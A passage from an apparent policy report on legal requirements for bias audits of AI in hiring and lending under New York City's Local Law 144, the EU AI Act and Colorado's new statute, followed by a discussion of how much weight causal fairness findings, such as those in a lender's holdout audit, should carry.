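New York City's Local Law 144 requires parity ratios for software used in hiring and promotion, so it doesn't cover the lender. It has applied since July 2023. According to the accounting firm PwC, employers must hire an independent auditor to calculate *selection rates* and *impact ratios* by race, by sex and by the two combined. A selection rate is the share of a category that the tool moves forward, and an impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. The law firm Fisher Phillips adds that the audit must take place before the employer uses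 the tool and is valid for at most a year.

*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these "disparate impact" audits because the only bias they measure is differences in selection. A hiring tool that picked 41% of each group would get a perfect impact ratio of 1, however unequally it treated people within strata. A holdout audit could reveal that inequality but would not replace the legally required ratios.

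DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city's enforcement agency has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

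The EU AI Act has a broader requirement, but it doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but software that offers help to existing borrowers might not count as high-risk. The European Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still in draft in July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

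According to a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers of high-risk systems will have to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The recital's wording does not call for parity ratios or causal evidence. A provider could include a holdout audit in these practices, but the wording does not require one or guarantee that it would be enough.

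The EU AI Act also affects who can do the audit. Article 4a lets providers, and companies that use AI systems, process data on race to detect bias when no other data will do. It forbids them to pass the data to other parties or let other parties see it. Read literally, this means an outside auditor would have to send code to the lender and receive only totals. The lender must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, which could hinder repeat audits. Sex is not among the special categories these rules cover, so an audit by sex would be easier.

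The EU AI Act allows trials on real people before a system reaches the market, but they suit this audit poorly. Article 60 requires approval from a national authority and limits a trial to six months, extendable once by another six. Measuring a 12-month outcome would leave no time to recruit borrowers, unless monitoring their accounts afterwards didn't count as testing. Article 61 requires informed consent, and borrowers who consent may differ from those who refuse.

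Colorado has moved away from requiring evidence about bias. Its 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement without that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The replacement also drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

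Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers lending and many other consequential decisions. Companies must tell people that they use automated technology, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. They don't have to audit for bias. They must keep compliance records for three years. These may include software versions and change logs but need not include the decision probabilities an auditor would want. Developers must notify the companies using their systems of material updates, which would help an auditor track retraining. Existing discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new rules is no defence, so a holdout audit could matter most as evidence in a lawsuit.

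### How much weight a causal finding should carry

A regulator who receives the lender's table has to decide what it justifies. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, October 2026) argues that causal claims about fairness can acquire more authority than their evidence supports. A result that holds only under certain assumptions may be reported without them, as a plain statement that a system is fair or unfair.

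Three algorithms that try to infer causes from observational data gave different results on a standard dataset about income. The first found that sex affected salary both directly and through factors such as marital status and hours worked. The second also found a direct effect of sex, but no causal path from race to salary. The third could confirm only an effect of marital status. An analyst who ran only the second might report that race has no effect on pay, even though this was the result of one method applied to one set of variables.

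Zanna and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose the assumptions and omissions that matter, and let others challenge their claims with credible alternatives. Institutions should accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and match the force of their response to the strength of the evidence and the stakes. A document called a *Causal Card* would record all this for each claim and label it stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.

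For the lender, the card might label the gap among borrowers who would default without a call "stable", because it is the same whether or not monotonicity is assumed, and the gap among preventable borrowers "assumption-sensitive". The lender could reasonably start phoning more of Group B based on the stable finding, but a regulator would need more evidence before fining the lender for treating preventable borrowers unequally.

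They also warn against treating a failure to establish unfairness as proof of fairness. The power calculation supports this warning, since an audit with a holdout of 200 people per group would miss the real gap among safe borrowers half the time.

The demonstration is a weaker objection to this audit than to the methods it tested, because a lottery removes most doubt about a call's average effect. Doubt remains about the choice of outcome, monotonicity and any covariates used for comparison. Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether anyone would use the cards well, and they offer no general rule for deciding which alternatives are credible enough to consider. They also acknowledge that institutions can understate uncertainty to get a system approved or overstate it to delay fixing one. A lender could call almost any unwelcome finding assumption-sensitive, so the auditor should assign the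 labels.
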